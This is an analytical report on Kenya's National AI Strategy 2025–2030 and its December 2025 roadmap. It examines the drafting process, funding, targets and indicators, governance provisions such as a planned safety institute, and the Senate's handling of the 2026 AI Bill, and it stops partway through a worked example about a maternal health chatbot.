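# Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030: goals, governance provisions and fit with the African Union's strategy

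## What the strategy is and how it was made

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is the country's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the Ministry) owns the document and launched it in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. Roughly the first 60 of its 88 pages describe the state of AI in the world, in Africa and in Kenya. The rest contain a vision, eight guiding principles and seven goals, with a list of projects under each goal.

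The strategy is a statement of government policy, not an Act of Parliament or a regulation. It puts no legal duty on anyone who builds, sells or uses AI, and it carries no penalties. Its passages on law concern laws that Kenya might write later. *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, treats the document as a set of action points and advises companies to watch for regulation over the following five years. One of the strategy's projects is to write a separate national policy on AI and emerging technologies.

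More than 500 people from government, industry and academia attended the launch, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, an article on BMZ Digital.Global, the German development ministry's digital platform. William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary who heads Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, told them that Kenya "will not be a spectator". The ministry's own account, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*, links the strategy to two older plans, the government's economic programme and the National Digital Master Plan for 2022–2032, which had already called for a national AI strategy.

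### Authors and funders

The Ministry takes sole responsibility for the contents, but the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that promotes the use of data in development, implemented the project and led the interviews, focus groups and town halls. In its brief notice of the launch, the Global Partnership describes its role only as support. Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi was lead consultant in a team of seven technical experts, most of them from the Global Partnership and Kenyan research centres.

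The European Union and the German development ministry, BMZ, funded the strategy's development through Germany's development agency, GIZ. GIZ's FAIR Forward programme gave technical advice throughout, according to BMZ Digital.Global. The Ministry also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support. The strategy does not include figures for what any of them spent.

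Foreign backing of this kind is common. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) notes that Rwanda and Senegal both published AI strategies in 2023 with help from development organisations, including FAIR Forward. In Kenya's case, such backing is slightly at odds with the strategy itself, in which the government lists heavy reliance on international funders as a weakness of the country's AI sector because it may limit the autonomy of local work.

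A steering committee and a working group guided the drafting. The steering committee had eight members, seven from the Ministry and one from GIZ. A larger body of people active in Kenyan AI elected the working group's 24 members from among themselves. GIZ staff held four of those seats, Ministry staff three, and Safaricom, the country's largest telecoms company, two. Other members came from Microsoft, law firms, start-ups, the Kenya Bureau of Standards and the Ministry of Defence. None of the listed members came from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which enforces the Data Protection Act.

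That absence fits how the drafters classified the interested parties. They listed developers, researchers and investors as groups that "must be involved", and regulators as a group with high influence but low interest, to "keep informed". They grouped citizens with companies and government departments as customers, to involve periodically. The classification of regulators seems a mistake, since the document says so much about governance and regulators would have to apply whatever rules came out of it.

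### What the consultation found

The drafters began by reviewing other countries' strategies. They then held three workshops with the larger group, which produced a first version of the vision, principles and main topics. The working group met six more times, twice online. The team also interviewed officials and development partners, held focus groups with industry, academia and civil society, ran town halls at innovation hubs in the counties, and conducted an online survey. They sorted the results into strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, and based the goals on that analysis. The process ended with two validation workshops, one for the public sector and one for the AI community. According to the Ministry, participants "were largely in agreement".

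It is hard to judge how representative the consultation was, because the strategy doesn't give the number of interviews, town hall participants or survey responses. Survey responses came from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from academics, civil society and business. Germany's deputy ambassador called the process a global example at the launch, but Germany had helped to pay for it. The findings probably reflect mainly the views of people who already follow AI, although the town halls partly correct for this.

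The people interviewed were confident about Kenya's start-ups, geothermal power and young workforce, and said more than 40,000 people had received some training in AI. They complained that government records are often still on paper, which leaves little data for training models, and that donors coordinate poorly. They also said that big technology companies take opportunities that might have gone to smaller Kenyan firms, and that many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, the labelling of examples from which models learn. Several wanted a definition of AI safety that fits the Global South, and clarity about who is responsible when a system does harm.

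Focus group participants repeatedly brought up data sovereignty (a country's control over data produced on its territory or about its people) and worried about Kenya's dependence on data centres abroad. They also wanted systems that work in local languages. People at the town halls were more concerned with jobs. They feared that automation would displace workers in labour-intensive industries, and they asked the government to consider a welfare system for those who lose their work to AI. Participants at every town hall raised AI's effects on critical thinking, misinformation and privacy.

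Survey respondents ranked research and development as their top priority, followed by education and training, then ethical guidelines and regulation. They disagreed about when to regulate. Some wanted to let AI develop its potential before the government imposed rules, and to have public participation shape policy, while others wanted clear policies and laws from the outset. The Ministry published no figures for the size of either group, so it is unclear which view was more common.

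In the other consultations, focus group participants warned that too much regulation could stifle small and medium-sized firms, while town hall participants asked for a unified legal framework that could still change with the technology. The Ministry chose to begin with soft regulation, meaning guidance and standards without legal penalties, and to follow it with an Act once AI has matured. Respondents agreed more on oversight. A majority wanted transparency in how AI systems reach decisions, and there was strong demand for independent bodies to supervise AI projects and regularly assess their effects.

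### Kenya's starting point in March 2025

Kenya had no law specific to AI when the strategy appeared. The closest was the Data Protection Act of 2019. Section 35 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or significantly affects them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented. Statutes on cybercrime, consumer protection and intellectual property cover some other harms. The Government of Kenya judged these laws insufficient for AI and described the regulatory environment as fragmented, with several bodies working independently.

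Several bodies had already tried to fill the gap. A government taskforce on blockchain and AI reported in 2019 that the challenge was to support innovation while protecting consumers, markets and human life. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya drafted a bill to regulate robotics and AI, but it won little support from the government, regulators or industry. On 8 April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The code was still a draft at the time of the strategy, and it had to be published as a legal notice before it could take effect.

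Kenya's infrastructure for AI was uneven. In early 2024 the country had 22.71 million internet users, or 40.8% of the population. Mobile connections outnumbered people, and all but 2% of Kenyans lived within reach of at least a basic 2G signal, so most people who were offline lived within mobile coverage. The Ministry also listed limited computing power, unreliable electricity and the high cost of energy as obstacles to running AI at scale.

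The Ministry drew on two outside readiness assessments. The first, from UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, checks how well prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It gives no overall score. Its main findings were that Kenya had a sound legal foundation but no AI-specific rules, too few women and minorities in the field, limited teaching of AI, and far more demand for digital skills than supply.

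The second was the 2023 edition of an index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, which scored governments out of 100 on their readiness to use AI in public services. The strategy mistakenly gives 40.19 as Kenya's score for both infrastructure and government, and 101st as its world rank for infrastructure. In the original index by Hankins and colleagues, 40.19 is Kenya's total score and 101st of 193 is its overall rank. The government score was 40.03, so the error in that figure is minor.

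The infrastructure error matters more. The index's country table doesn't give an infrastructure score for Kenya, but it can be calculated. Kenya scored 51.58 for data and infrastructure together, which is the simple average of three scores. The strategy gives two of them, 44.44 for data availability and 63.67 for how well data represent the population. The third, infrastructure, is therefore about 46.6, well above the Sub-Saharan average of 25.98.

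The strategy omits Kenya's weakest result in the index, a score of 28.95 for its technology sector. The Ministry quotes only one of the score's three parts, 48.8 for innovation capacity. If that figure is right, the other two parts, the maturity of the sector and the skills of its workers, averaged about 19. The sector score was probably the most useful number in the index for a government that wants to lead Africa in building AI models.

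Later editions have replaced these scores. Kenya rose to 93rd in the 2024 edition, which placed it eighth in Africa, according to the Kenyan broadcaster Citizen (Mwaniki, 2025). The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) ranks it 68th of 195 countries and third in Sub-Saharan Africa, behind South Africa and Mauritius. Some press reports, including one by iAfrica, put Kenya at 65th, a rank from a December 2025 version that Oxford Insights withdrew because of wrong scores. As of late October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its latest.

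Kenya's rise from 101st to 68th does not measure two years of progress, because the index changed. Iida and colleagues now assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, rather than how ready it is to use AI in public services, and they replaced 39 indicators with 69. Kenya's best result was 18th in the world on the new measure of resilience, which covers how a government handles the social and security risks of AI. A clear national policy vision also raises a country's score on the new index, so publishing the strategy may account for some of the improved rank.

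### Vision, principles and structure

The strategy's formal vision is for Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research, innovation and commercialisation, for the sake of inclusive development. The executive summary describes the goal differently, first as making Kenya Africa's leading hub for "model innovation" and, a page later, as making it a global leader in the development of AI models.

Eight principles are to guide the work:

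- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- participation and co-creation
- transparency and accountability
- ethical and responsible AI, which includes safety, security and respect for human decisions
- cultural preservation and relevance to local needs
- environmental sustainability
- economic benefit and self-sufficiency, with Kenya as a net exporter of AI
- a "local first" approach to talent, resources and solutions

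Most of these principles could appear in any national AI strategy. The last two and the one on culture are more distinctive, and they respond to worries about foreign dependence raised in the focus groups. The principles are not ranked, so they give an official no rule for choosing between a cheaper foreign system and a local one, or between building a new data centre and limiting energy use.

The strategy has seven themes below its principles. Three are pillars, which form the core of the strategy, and four are enablers that support them. Each theme has one goal with objectives under it, and each objective has a set of numbered actions that the Ministry calls flagship projects.

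| Theme | Role | Goal, in brief | Objectives | Flagship projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI digital infrastructure | Pillar | Modernise national infrastructure for AI | 6 | 12 |
| 2. Data | Pillar | Build a lasting supply of usable data | 3 | 11 |
| 3. AI research and innovation | Pillar | Develop advanced local models and products | 4 | 16 |
| 4. Talent | Enabler | Train a pipeline of AI workers | 4 | 16 |
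| 5. Governance | Enabler | Create agile governance and adaptable law | 4 | 13 |
| 6. Investment | Enabler | Speed up public and private investment | 3 | 8 |
| 7. Ethics, equity and inclusion | Enabler | Foster ethical and inclusive AI | 3 | 11 |

In total, the strategy has 27 objectives and 87 flagship projects, which is a long list for five years, and some of the projects hardly merit the label "flagship". The distinction between pillars and enablers is also somewhat loose. At the launch, Kabogo named the second pillar as "Data and AI Governance", although the text lists governance as an enabler.

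The strategy presents its 87 projects in tables with four columns: objective, flagship projects, intermediate outcomes and key performance indicators. The tables have no columns for the responsible body, cost or deadline. A handful of projects include a time limit in their wording, such as "within 5 years", but for most, a reader cannot tell who should act, with what money or by when. The executive summary proposes working in phases, with investment in policy, infrastructure and skills first and milestones such as research hubs and pilot projects later, but gives no dates.

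The indicators are also weak. Most are bare counts, such as the number of AI start-ups or the number of laws reviewed, with neither a starting value nor a target, so almost any result could pass as progress. Some do have targets, such as two public-private partnership projects in five years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entry for Kenya, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), records that a monitoring mechanism exists and cites these same indicators as its basis, but the strategy lists creating a monitoring and evaluation framework as a future milestone. According to the OECD entry, nobody had evaluated the strategy as of April 2026, though the government expected to do so.

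## Infrastructure, data, research, talent and investment: the projects and their targets

The goals for infrastructure, data, research, talent and investment (Goals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) contain 63 of the strategy's 87 flagship projects. Only five of these have a number or a deadline in their wording. In December 2025 the government followed the strategy with an implementation roadmap, which adds some dates and changes some priorities but does little to explain where the money will come from.

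### Infrastructure

Goal 1 is to modernise the national digital infrastructure so that people can use and develop AI. The government plans a national broadband programme, including 5G, and more edge computing, which processes data on or near the device that collects it instead of in a distant data centre. Edge computing suits places with poor connections because a phone or sensor can run a small model without the internet.

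The broadband indicator is the share of the country with coverage. This is probably the wrong measure, because most people who are offline already live within mobile coverage. The roadmap gives the cost of devices and data as the reason they are offline. Coverage could therefore reach 100% while most Kenyans still cannot use an AI service.

The largest computing project is to build three AI-capable data centres within five years (1.2.1). They are to meet TIA-942, an American standard that covers power supply, cooling, cabling and backup systems. The standard sets no minimum for computing power, so three small centres would meet the target. The government also wants to link public-sector data centres into a high-performance computing cluster, in which many machines work together on one job.

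The strategy's only energy project is to review the power supply to digital infrastructure and raise the green share. Its indicator is the percentage of data centre power that comes from green sources. The government could raise this percentage even if the power supply remained as unreliable as it is now.

The hardware projects are more ambitious. The government wants more local centres for assembling devices, and a national factory making AI-specific chips within five years (1.4.2). It would measure progress by the number of chips made and exported, the number of new jobs, and any fall in the average price of a computing device. The remaining projects under this goal concern cybersecurity and partnerships with foreign governments and technology companies.

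### Data

Goal 2 is to create a lasting supply of data for AI. The government plans a national data policy, a legal framework for sharing data, and common standards so that ministries and companies can combine their records. Local data labs would give researchers and developers access to cleaned and checked datasets. These projects address the tendency of ministries and departments to keep their data to themselves.

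One indicator, the adoption of a national data policy, is either met or not met. The government may already have met it, since the roadmap lists a National Data Governance Policy of 2025 among Kenya's existing policies. Most of the other indicators are percentages, such as the reduction in "data silos".

Three projects concern control over data. The government would strengthen data residency, the requirement to store or process certain data inside the country (2.1.4). It would also classify data collected in Kenya or from Kenyans and regulate access to it (2.1.5), and control the flow of data across the border (2.2.3). It argues that dependence on foreign data centres could expose the country to privacy breaches, outside manipulation and threats to national security.

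The project tables don't specify which data must stay in Kenya, or whether a company may keep a second copy abroad. The government would measure the share of locally produced data that meets "the standards of sovereignty", but those standards still have to be written.

If strict data residency rules took effect before Kenya had enough computing capacity of its own, start-ups that rent foreign cloud services would have to compete for scarce local capacity. This could well happen, because the roadmap schedules new data sovereignty policies for 2026–2027 and one of the new data centres for 2028–2030. A narrow rule, such as one covering only health or security records, would be much less risky than a broad one.

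### Research and innovation

Goal 3 is to develop advanced AI models and products suited to Kenya. The government would set up centres of excellence in different regions, encourage universities and companies to work together, and upgrade technology hubs so they can mentor young firms. It would prioritise models that address pressing social problems, with a focus on edge and small models (3.2.5).

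That focus is probably the strategy's most sensible technical choice, because small models need the least power and hardware. But it fits poorly with one of the goal's indicators, the number of "foundational" models developed locally. Foundation models are general-purpose systems trained on very large amounts of data, and training one from scratch usually takes far more computing power than Kenya has.

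The other indicators include academic papers, patents, operating start-ups, and the share of Kenyans who use local AI products instead of foreign ones. That share would be a good test of self-sufficiency, but it is hard to measure because many people use AI inside other products without knowing who made it. The government gives no current figure for it.

Public procurement may be the strongest tool under this goal. The government would review its purchasing rules so that public bodies give priority to locally developed AI (3.3.3). Officials and innovators told the drafters that the state could act as an anchor customer, and a government contract can keep a small firm in business in a way that a mentoring scheme can't. But departments may pay more or get a weaker product. The strategy also doesn't define "local", so it's unclear whether a Kenyan chatbot that runs on an American model would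 qualify.

For start-ups, the government promises an online toolkit with access to data centres and public data, free cloud credits and development tools for 500 firms (3.4.3).

The priority sectors are health, education, agriculture, public services, security, small business, the creative industries and sustainability. Proposed uses include a maternal health chatbot in local languages, tutoring systems, fertiliser recommendations and audio information for farmers, but there are no examples yet for security, small business or sustainability.

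### Talent

Goal 4 is to build a pipeline of AI workers. The government would develop and introduce an AI curriculum in schools and train teachers. For universities and colleges, it plans common AI courses and specialised programmes based on employers' needs. Two existing schemes for young people, the Presidential Digital Talent Programme and the Public Service Internship Programme, would offer specialisation in AI and data analysis. To fill gaps in the meantime, the government would recruit abroad and review its work visa policy to favour AI specialists.

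The talent indicators are the numbers of schools that teach basic AI and data skills, people with "deep AI skills", specialists working in Kenya and foreign professionals recruited. The last of the seven projects listed is to map the country's AI talent and find the gaps, though this ought to come before the others.

The list of 16 talent projects has some padding. One project, on partnerships for training and placement, repeats the wording of a whole objective in the same table, and two others are both commitments to train AI trainers. The published section on Kenya's skills gap still contains a drafting note that begins "Expand this definition to include different types of skills".

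Retaining skilled workers is a harder problem. The government lists brain drain as a challenge because these workers can earn more abroad. Mentoring and job placement may help a little, but no project directly addresses pay. Better training could even increase emigration if local industry doesn't grow as fast.

### Investment

Goal 6 is to speed up public and private investment in AI. The government would encourage investment in Kenyan AI from pension funds, capital markets and foreign companies. It would also train at least 1,000 potential investors to judge AI products (6.1.4), create special economic zones for AI with favourable tax and business rules, and publicise at least 50 successful technology start-ups (6.3.2).

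The main public source of money would be a national innovation fund for AI and emerging technologies (6.2.1). The fund would draw on the 2% of GDP that Kenya intends for research through its National Research Fund. That percentage is a poor guide to the money available, since the government itself reports underinvestment in AI research and a lack of state funding for it. The indicator is the share of the National Research Fund that goes to AI, so it could suggest success even if the total amount were small.

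The indicator for foreign investment has a similar flaw. It counts only money invested in the special economic zones, so it would exclude foreign money for a large data centre built outside them.

### Testing the targets

Across the five goals, five projects and two indicators have a number or a deadline.

| Target | Number | Deadline in the text |
|---|---|---|
| AI-capable data centres (1.2.1) | 3 | Five years |
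| National AI-chip factory (1.4.2) | 1 | Five years |
| Public-private infrastructure projects (indicator for 1.6) | 2 | Five years |
| Pass rate on cybersecurity audits (indicator for 1.5) | 100% | None |
| Start-ups supported by the toolkit (3.4.3) | 500 | None |
| Potential investors trained (6.1.4) | 1,000 | None |
| Successful start-ups publicised (6.3.2) | 50 | None |

Kenya could easily meet several of these targets with little effect. A lenient audit would produce a high pass rate, and a thousand people could attend an investment course without going on to invest. The data centres and the chip factory, however, would require large sums and would change what Kenya can do.

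The chip factory is the least realistic target in the strategy. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a new factory for them usually costs more than $10 billion. It needs uninterrupted power, a great deal of very pure water and a large specialised workforce. The Government of Kenya lists inconsistent electricity and water supplies and a "huge shortage" of advanced AI experts among the country's limitations, and notes that a few companies in developed economies dominate the supply of AI chips. Kenya could perhaps assemble or package simpler chips by 2030, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips that train and run large models. The government may agree, since the roadmap's project lists don't include the factory.

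The target for data centres is much more plausible. Kenya already has several private ones, and a national data centre at Konza, the government's planned technology city, serves more than 100 public bodies and companies. The roadmap schedules an upgrade of Konza for AI and a new centre in Baringo, a county in the Rift Valley, for 2026–2027, and another new centre in Nairobi for 2028–2030. These seem to be the three promised centres, though one would be an upgrade rather than a new building.

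Power and chips are the harder part. The roadmap's designs allow for racks of AI servers that draw more than 100 kilowatts each. They also aim for a power usage effectiveness below 1.3, meaning the whole site uses less than 1.3 times as much electricity as the computers alone. A hundred such racks would need about 10 megawatts for the computers and up to 13 megawatts in total. The government proposes geothermal energy from the Rift Valley, which is an advantage because it is clean and doesn't depend on the weather. But in the same document it calls inconsistent supply and high electricity costs major barriers to AI data centres. Kenya would also have to import the chips, which are subject to high prices, shortages and possible export controls.

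Kenya could have three certified data centres by 2030 and still lack the computing power to train large models. The target would be more useful if it specified the number of chips or the power capacity.

The strategy also cites a $1 billion commitment by Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as evidence of strong government support for AI. The money is for green infrastructure and local language models. In December 2025 the roadmap still described the investment as a pledge, and its lists of planned data centres don't name the project. On that evidence, the strategy was wrong to count the project as an existing strength. If the companies build it, it could add more computing capacity than anything the state has planned, but it would be foreign-owned, and the government says it wants to reduce that kind of dependence.

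### The roadmap of December 2025

The roadmap is 144 pages long, much of it about network equipment. It has five priorities:

- advanced digital infrastructure
- secure datasets and a national large language model
- AI applications in important sectors
- research, talent and international cooperation
- flexible governance and inclusive development

Investment is the only one of the strategy's seven themes without a clear place in this list.

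The document gives some of the numbers that the strategy lacks. Its targets for 5G coverage are 20% of the population in 2025–2027, 50% in 2027–2029 and 80% from about 2030. It also repeats an older national plan to lay 100,000 km of fibre cable, of which the state would build 52,000 km and private companies 48,000 km. The cable would connect 40,000 schools, 20,000 government institutions and 13,000 health facilities.

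One government programme had laid 2,193 km of fibre in 19 underserved counties, 88% of its target. The national network had reached 13,590 km, but the strategy's target is to pass 100,000 km in 2027. Even if the 13,590 km leaves out private cable, Kenya looks very unlikely to meet that target.

The plan for language models is more cautious than the strategy's talk of leadership. In 2026–2027 the government would adapt existing large language models to Kenyan needs by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on local data. Training models in Kenya would follow in 2028–2030. This order makes sense because fine-tuning is far cheaper and would show whether the local datasets are any good. However, it is harder to reconcile with the roadmap's aim of full national control over the models' technology and architecture, since a fine-tuned model keeps the design its original developer chose.

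The project list gives tourism, seaports, railways, roads and airports their own sections, although none is a priority sector in the strategy. Agriculture has no section, and the list schedules AI applications for it in 2028–2030. This is a strange choice for a country where so many people work in farming, but farmers may benefit earlier from a "digital villages" programme, which includes online markets and better rural connections.

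The roadmap attributes to the strategy a goal of training 350,000 teachers, 300,000 public servants and 10,000 experts, but these numbers do not appear in the strategy's talent tables. The benefits listed for smart seaports include shorter waits for airline passengers, in text that also appears in the section on airports, which suggests careless editing.

The project lists sort actions by field and by period (2026–2027 or 2028–2030), which is an improvement on the strategy, but they don't name a responsible body, a budget or an indicator for each project. The roadmap describes roles only in general terms: government opens up demand, public investment bodies connect companies to computing centres, and operators provide services. Several of the network plans continue until 2035, five years after the strategy ends.

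### Cost and funding

*Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, puts the strategy's cost at Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion) and reports that the government has yet to fully resolve the financing. The article gives no source for the figure, and the roadmap has no overall budget to check it against.

The figure is best treated as a rough indication. Spread over five years, it comes to about $236 million a year. It is unclear whether the figure covers only public spending or private investment as well. The difference is large, because the Microsoft and G42 pledge alone would equal about 85% of the total. The figure is too small to cover an advanced chip factory at normal prices.

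Under the roadmap, the Universal Service Fund, which finances communications in underserved areas, would help pay for fibre and public Wi-Fi. Data centre parks would get favourable terms on land, electricity and tax. The roadmap also promises dedicated funding for start-ups and research but gives no amount, and it does not list the strategy's innovation fund among its projects.

Michael Michie, who runs the technology company EverseTech and served on the strategy's working group, told The Standard that computing power, cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services were still underfunded in Kenya. He saw an opening in the $1 billion programme for AI projects across Africa that the United Arab Emirates announced in November 2025, but argued that Kenya should insist on local capability, local control where needed and benefits for the local economy.

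The government accepts much of the criticism about feasibility. In the roadmap, it acknowledges old infrastructure, scattered data and limited institutional capacity, and plans to build in stages. It would reuse existing facilities, begin with pilot projects and expand the data centres in prefabricated modules, which it expects to cut set-up time from 10–15 months to 1–3. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about construction speed, but it doesn't settle who will pay for the chips and electricity. The Baringo centre, due for construction by the end of 2027, will be the first large test of that funding.

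## Governance, safety and ethics: what is promised and what has been done

The remaining 24 flagship projects, under Goals 5 and 7, include a national AI policy, a safety institute and a complaints route for citizens. There is little sign that the government had completed any of them by December 2026. One senator proposed a bill to regulate AI sooner, but a Senate committee recommended dropping it.

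### The risks the government names

The Government of Kenya lists eight main concerns about AI. The first is job losses, especially in manufacturing, farming and services. Others include unequal access, loss of control over data, bias, surveillance, and the energy that data centres and large language models use. Another is that Kenya could have too little AI, fall behind and only consume other countries' products. A separate table of challenges adds automated phishing and other cyberattacks, as well as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video that can spread false stories).

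The projects only partly address these concerns. None of the 87 helps people who lose their work to AI, although the government promises to review employment law. To counter disinformation, it plans partnerships with global technology companies and a public awareness campaign. No project deals specifically with surveillance, even though security is a priority sector for AI. An impact assessment might identify an intrusive police system, but it's unclear whether security agencies would have to carry one out.

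The strategy does not discuss loss of human control over advanced AI, or catastrophic misuse such as help with building biological weapons. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, which Kenya, 27 other countries and the European Union signed in 2023 and which warns of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The omission is understandable, because Kenya doesn't train such models and has little influence over the countries that do. But the government plans to adapt foreign models for its own use, and the adapted versions would retain some of the original models' faults. A safety institute would also need a clear mandate on whether to cover these risks.

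People interviewed for the strategy asked for a definition of AI safety that fits the Global South, but its table of key terms has no entry for AI safety. The closest is a definition of responsible AI in Africa, which centres on differences in power and information between the groups that AI affects. That definition is a reasonable starting point for policy, but it includes nothing an engineer could test.

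### Goal 5: standards, a safety institute and law

Goal 5 is to establish agile governance and an adaptable legal framework. Its first two projects are a national policy on AI and emerging technologies (5.1.1) and a cybersecurity policy (5.1.2). The AI policy should settle which public body is responsible for what, since the government describes the present arrangements as fragmented.

The government would then write local ethical and safety standards (5.2.1). It would apply them through safety audits, technical regulations and conformity assessment (5.2.2). In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets a stated standard. Technical regulations matter most, because a company can ignore a standard until a regulation makes it compulsory. The project tables don't specify which systems would need an assessment, who would do it, or whether a company could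 certify its own product.

The Kenya Bureau of Standards drafted a code of practice in 2024. The December 2025 roadmap does not list the code among existing policies, and it is unclear whether the Bureau has finalised it since.

The strategy commits to a national AI risk and safety institute (5.2.3) in a single line, with no mandate, budget or powers. The roadmap adds a purpose, to lead research, oversight and capacity building, but no date. These details matter because safety institutes do different jobs. Britain's institute tests advanced models and advises the government but is not a regulator, whereas an institute that supervised companies would need legal power to demand information from them. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, before it had its own institute, and it doesn't appear to have opened one since.

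The legal projects begin with a review of existing laws on employment, intellectual property and computer misuse (5.3.1). The government would also harmonise data, tax and cybersecurity law across East Africa (5.3.2). It would start with soft regulation of AI (5.3.3) and set up regulatory sandboxes (5.3.5). A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules so that the regulator can learn what rules are needed. An Act on AI and other emerging technologies would follow "as AI matures in Kenya" (5.3.4).

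Using sandboxes to inform the Act is sensible, and Kenya's Capital Markets Authority has run one for financial products since 2019. But the government sets no test for when AI has matured, such as a number of users, a level of spending or a type of incident. The indicator counts the laws reviewed and enacted, so reviewing ten old statutes would score higher than enacting one good Act.

### Goal 7: protections for citizens

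Goal 7, to foster ethical, equitable and inclusive AI, has the more concrete protections. The government would establish a mandatory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector (7.1.1), the only project under either goal that the strategy calls mandatory. The government would also write guidelines for buying and using AI in government (7.1.2) and ethical standards for particular sectors (7.1.3). Citizens would get a complaints and redress mechanism (7.1.4), possibly through the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's Ombudsman.

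The impact assessment would not cover private banks or employers. Other projects are broader in scope but less demanding, including a public collection of ethical uses of AI, policies on data labelling to reduce bias, and training for government employees.

The indicator for the four projects under 7.1 is a fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI. This is a bad measure because a working complaints route would give people somewhere to report incidents, so the number of reports would rise, at least at first. A ministry could also meet the target by making it hard to complain. The share of complaints that officials resolve, and how long they take, would be more useful measures.

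### What changed from the January 2025 draft

Two months before the launch, the Ministry had produced a draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025). Its 13 governance projects are nearly the same as the final ones, and most of the changes slightly strengthen the text. The final version adds safety audits to conformity assessment, and "AI rights" to the planned ethical framework (7.2.2). It also adds a project on including women, people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups (7.2.5).

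The Ministry added a reference to monitoring and oversight mechanisms to the final version, and a passage on automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance. It doesn't name a body to enforce any of these additions or explain what AI rights are. A smaller change is more clearly an improvement, as the final version measures AI literacy by the increase in public awareness instead of the number of campaigns and workshops used in the draft.

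Unlike the final version, the draft also explains how the drafters chose the projects. They generated 593 options, graded them from A to D, and kept those graded A, meaning "vital to survival as Kenya". These included the public collection of ethical uses of AI, which suggests that the grading was not very strict.

### Progress since the launch

The roadmap repeats goal 5 almost word for word and gives no dates for the national AI policy, the safety institute or the Act. Its annex of recommended policies does give dates, but they roughly reverse the strategy's plan to start with soft regulation. Regulation of AI applications and measures on generative AI services come in 2026–2027, and guidelines on ethical and security risks come in 2028–2030. The annex omits goal 7's impact assessment and complaints route.

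In June 2026 the government set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI. The committee could reduce the fragmentation because ministers can settle disputes between departments, but it can't impose legal duties on private companies.

The national AI policy was still unfinished in December 2026. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo) connects work on the policy with a new AI safety report, which gives policymakers evidence but recommends no specific policies. A national defence against cyberattacks and disinformation is so far only a proposal from a government technical committee, according to *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026).

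The government's preferred order has also been hard to follow. In July 2026, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government's approach as a dedicated bill combined with tighter cybercrime law, which is not soft regulation.

### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* reports that the bill was meant to align Kenya with both the strategy and the European Union's AI Act. The bill shares much with the strategy, including sandboxes, impact assessments and a complaints route, but it would have introduced binding law straight away.

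Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes an AI Commissioner who would sort AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Operating a system of unacceptable risk would be a crime, except where later regulations allowed it. Anyone who provided or deployed a high-risk system would first have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and would also have to keep records and make the system's decisions explainable. Where AI affected employment, providers would have to assess likely job losses and respond with measures such as retraining, a requirement that goes further than anything in the strategy.

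The Commissioner could inspect premises, demand information and impose fines. The office would be formally independent, but the President could remove the Commissioner for incompetence on a Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, which is weak protection for someone who would have to supervise ministries.

The bill also had drafting problems. It would class systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment or public administration as high-risk, so an app that recommends fertiliser would seem to face the same duties as a system that decides who gets a loan. The penalties were poorly graded too. Failure to assess effects on jobs carried the same maximum penalty as operating a banned system: Sh5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. A fine of that size could close a start-up but would have little effect on a global technology company.

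The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that committee members thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. Ngugi also mentions fines based on a company's turnover, which would be higher for larger firms, but Parliament's digest lists only the fixed maximums.

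On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported a further reason, that legislation should wait for a national AI policy. This is the more serious obstacle because Nyamu could answer the first objection with lighter penalties and a narrower definition of high risk, but she can't supply the policy. The recommendation leaves the final decision to the full Senate.

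### A worked example: the maternal health chatbot

If the Ministry of Health deployed the proposed maternal health chatbot, a mistake could be dangerous. For example, a woman might describe heavy bleeding in Dholuo and the chatbot might fail to treat it as an emergency.

| Stage | If every provision were in force | Under the law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Guidelines for accountable AI procurement (7.1.2) | General procurement law |
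| Before launch | Ethical impact assessment (7.1.1), health-sector standards (7.1.3), conformity assessment or safety audit (5.2.2), possibly a sandbox trial (5.3.5) | Data protection impact assessment, if the use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk |
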